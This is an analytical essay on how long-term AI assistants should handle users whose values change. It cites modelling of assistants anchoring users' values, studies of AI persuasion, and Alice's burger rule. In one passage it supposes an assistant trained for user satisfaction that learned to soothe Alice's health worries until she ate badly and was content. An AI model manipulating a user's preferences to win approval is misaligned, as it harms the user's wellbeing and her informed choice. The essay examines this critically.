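An assistant that remembers its user for years could be slow to notice real changes in the user's values, and could also slow those changes down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with equations and simulations. In their model, each user's values move towards whatever suits their changing circumstances, and the assistant keeps updating its estimate of those values. Talking to the assistant pulls the user's values back towards that estimate, which is always somewhat out of date.

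For a single user and steady change, the user's values end up trailing their circumstances by this many steps:

lag = (α + λ) / (λw)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and w is how fast the user adapts. (This α is unrelated to Pettigrew's weights.) In the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, which gives a lag of 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps. With the same pull but an assistant that updated five times as fast, it would be 24.

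The user may not notice the assistant's pull, because the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them depends only on λ and the speed of change. The assistant therefore seems to fit equally well however hard it pulls. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation, a sudden change in circumstances left strongly anchored users badly adapted for the rest of the run, but they kept using their assistants heavily.

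Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul and Pettigrew to argue that anchoring people to their present values may keep them from transformative experiences, and that an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to their future selves. They suggest that the assistant should anchor the user less strongly and update faster when the user is poorly suited to their circumstances.

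That remedy depends on the model's assumption that circumstances determine which values are best. By this measure, someone who learns to love an oppressive regime has adapted well. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making ethical claims and that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity, but an assistant that followed their remedy would have to distinguish people who are resisting from people who are merely stuck. If people reverse themselves as often as the kidney study suggests, an assistant that revised its picture of someone after every surprise would also often be responding to noise.

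### Which instruction to follow

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train assistants to meet agreed standards for good assistance rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It helps people make informed decisions when the choice is hard, without pretending to know which option is best, and it lets their values grow without manipulating them.

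Developers already write standards of this general kind. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models and directly shapes how they behave. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has evolved substantially since its first version in 2024, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced one of the revisions, OpenAI said that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", avoid steering them with an agenda, try to understand their goals, and offer criticism when appropriate. An assistant that followed this advice would probably ask Alice what had changed and mention her health. But "their own best decisions" could mean best by the standards she had when she made the rule or by the ones she has now.

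The assistant has to decide now whether to order Alice's burger despite her earlier rule. The case for ordering it is that she is a competent adult, she will live with the consequences, and the assistant knows very little about why she changed her mind. The main objection is that she made the rule for this situation. If the assistant drops the rule as soon as she asks, she can't use the assistant to bind herself. Training assistants to satisfy the latest request also gives them an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

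Holding her to the rule would respect what she asked for, and the assistant would gain nothing by winning her later approval. But she may have made the rule while frightened, without knowing that an occasional burger would do her little harm. Unlike someone with advanced dementia, she can also still understand the rule and why she made it, so the assistant would need a strong reason to hold her to it against her will. The assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by asking her, when she makes the rule, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a day's notice, which would usually give a craving time to pass and would delay a lasting change of mind by only a day.

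If nobody arranged that, the assistant can ask Alice now, which is the most direct way to get the reasons that the kidney study lacked. "Is this just for tonight, or do you want to drop the rule?" would separate a lapse from a change of mind, and "Have you heard from your doctor?" might reveal that she had learned something. But people often can't say why they changed, and the wording of a question can influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Similarly, asking Alice whether she is sure she wants to give up on her health favors keeping the rule.

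The assistant could also do whatever is easiest to undo, such as suspending the rule for a month instead of deleting it. Then it doesn't need to know why Alice changed her mind. This matters far more for selling a house than for ordering a burger. But keeping options open takes time and money, and some offers expire. This approach also has the same weakness as Joan's trial year, since a month without the rule may change whether Alice wants it back.

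If she asks for a burger, the assistant should probably ask one short question and then do as she says. If she asks it to cancel an operation, it has good reason to ask more questions and to see whether the operation can be postponed before giving up the date. Refusing a competent person who keeps asking for weeks is hard to justify unless she set up the rule specifically to withstand repeated requests.

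### When the assistant helped to change the person

In the full version of Alice's story, the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Her contentment can't show that the assistant served her well, because the assistant helped produce it, just as a nudge can't be justified by approval that the nudge produced.

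This can happen without anyone intending it, and assistants do seem able to change people's minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy question. They also cite work by Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's story, and a reason not to treat every change an AI causes as suspect. The rule that gives every possible self a veto would have let the conspiracy theorist forbid those conversations.

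Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. One condition is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back with the preferences they have ended up with. Alice would, so this condition doesn't protect her. Another caps how far and how fast an assistant may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the cap and the choice of baseline open. A cap would limit the damage, but it would limit a good influence just as much. A third condition is that the assistant mustn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate where their preferences depend on them. This would rule out the false reassurance that Alice's problem was nothing to worry about, but not an assistant that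 told her only true things and, over many evenings, got her to care less about them. Kanwal and Tran also want assistants to avoid closing off people's options when it is unclear what they want, and to avoid setting their short-term wants against their longer-term values.

Developers could learn more by giving a feature to some users at random and comparing them with the rest. If the feature reliably leaves people less worried about their health, regardless of how healthy they are, then developers can predict the direction of the change in advance, which, by the Reflection Principle, counts against calling it learning. The comparison would show the feature's effect on users in general, but not whether Alice would have lost interest in vegetables anyway.

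An assistant that has probably helped to change her still shouldn't try to change her back, because that would be more influence of the same kind. A system built to serve Bob's first preferences, those of a conspiracy theorist, would do the same to him whenever he recovered. The assistant can correct anything false or one-sided it told her, show her the reasons she gave when she made the rule, and suggest that she talk to her doctor or to a friend who hasn't spent months reassuring her. If she still wants to drop the rule, the assistant should drop it, but its developers shouldn't count her satisfaction as a success.
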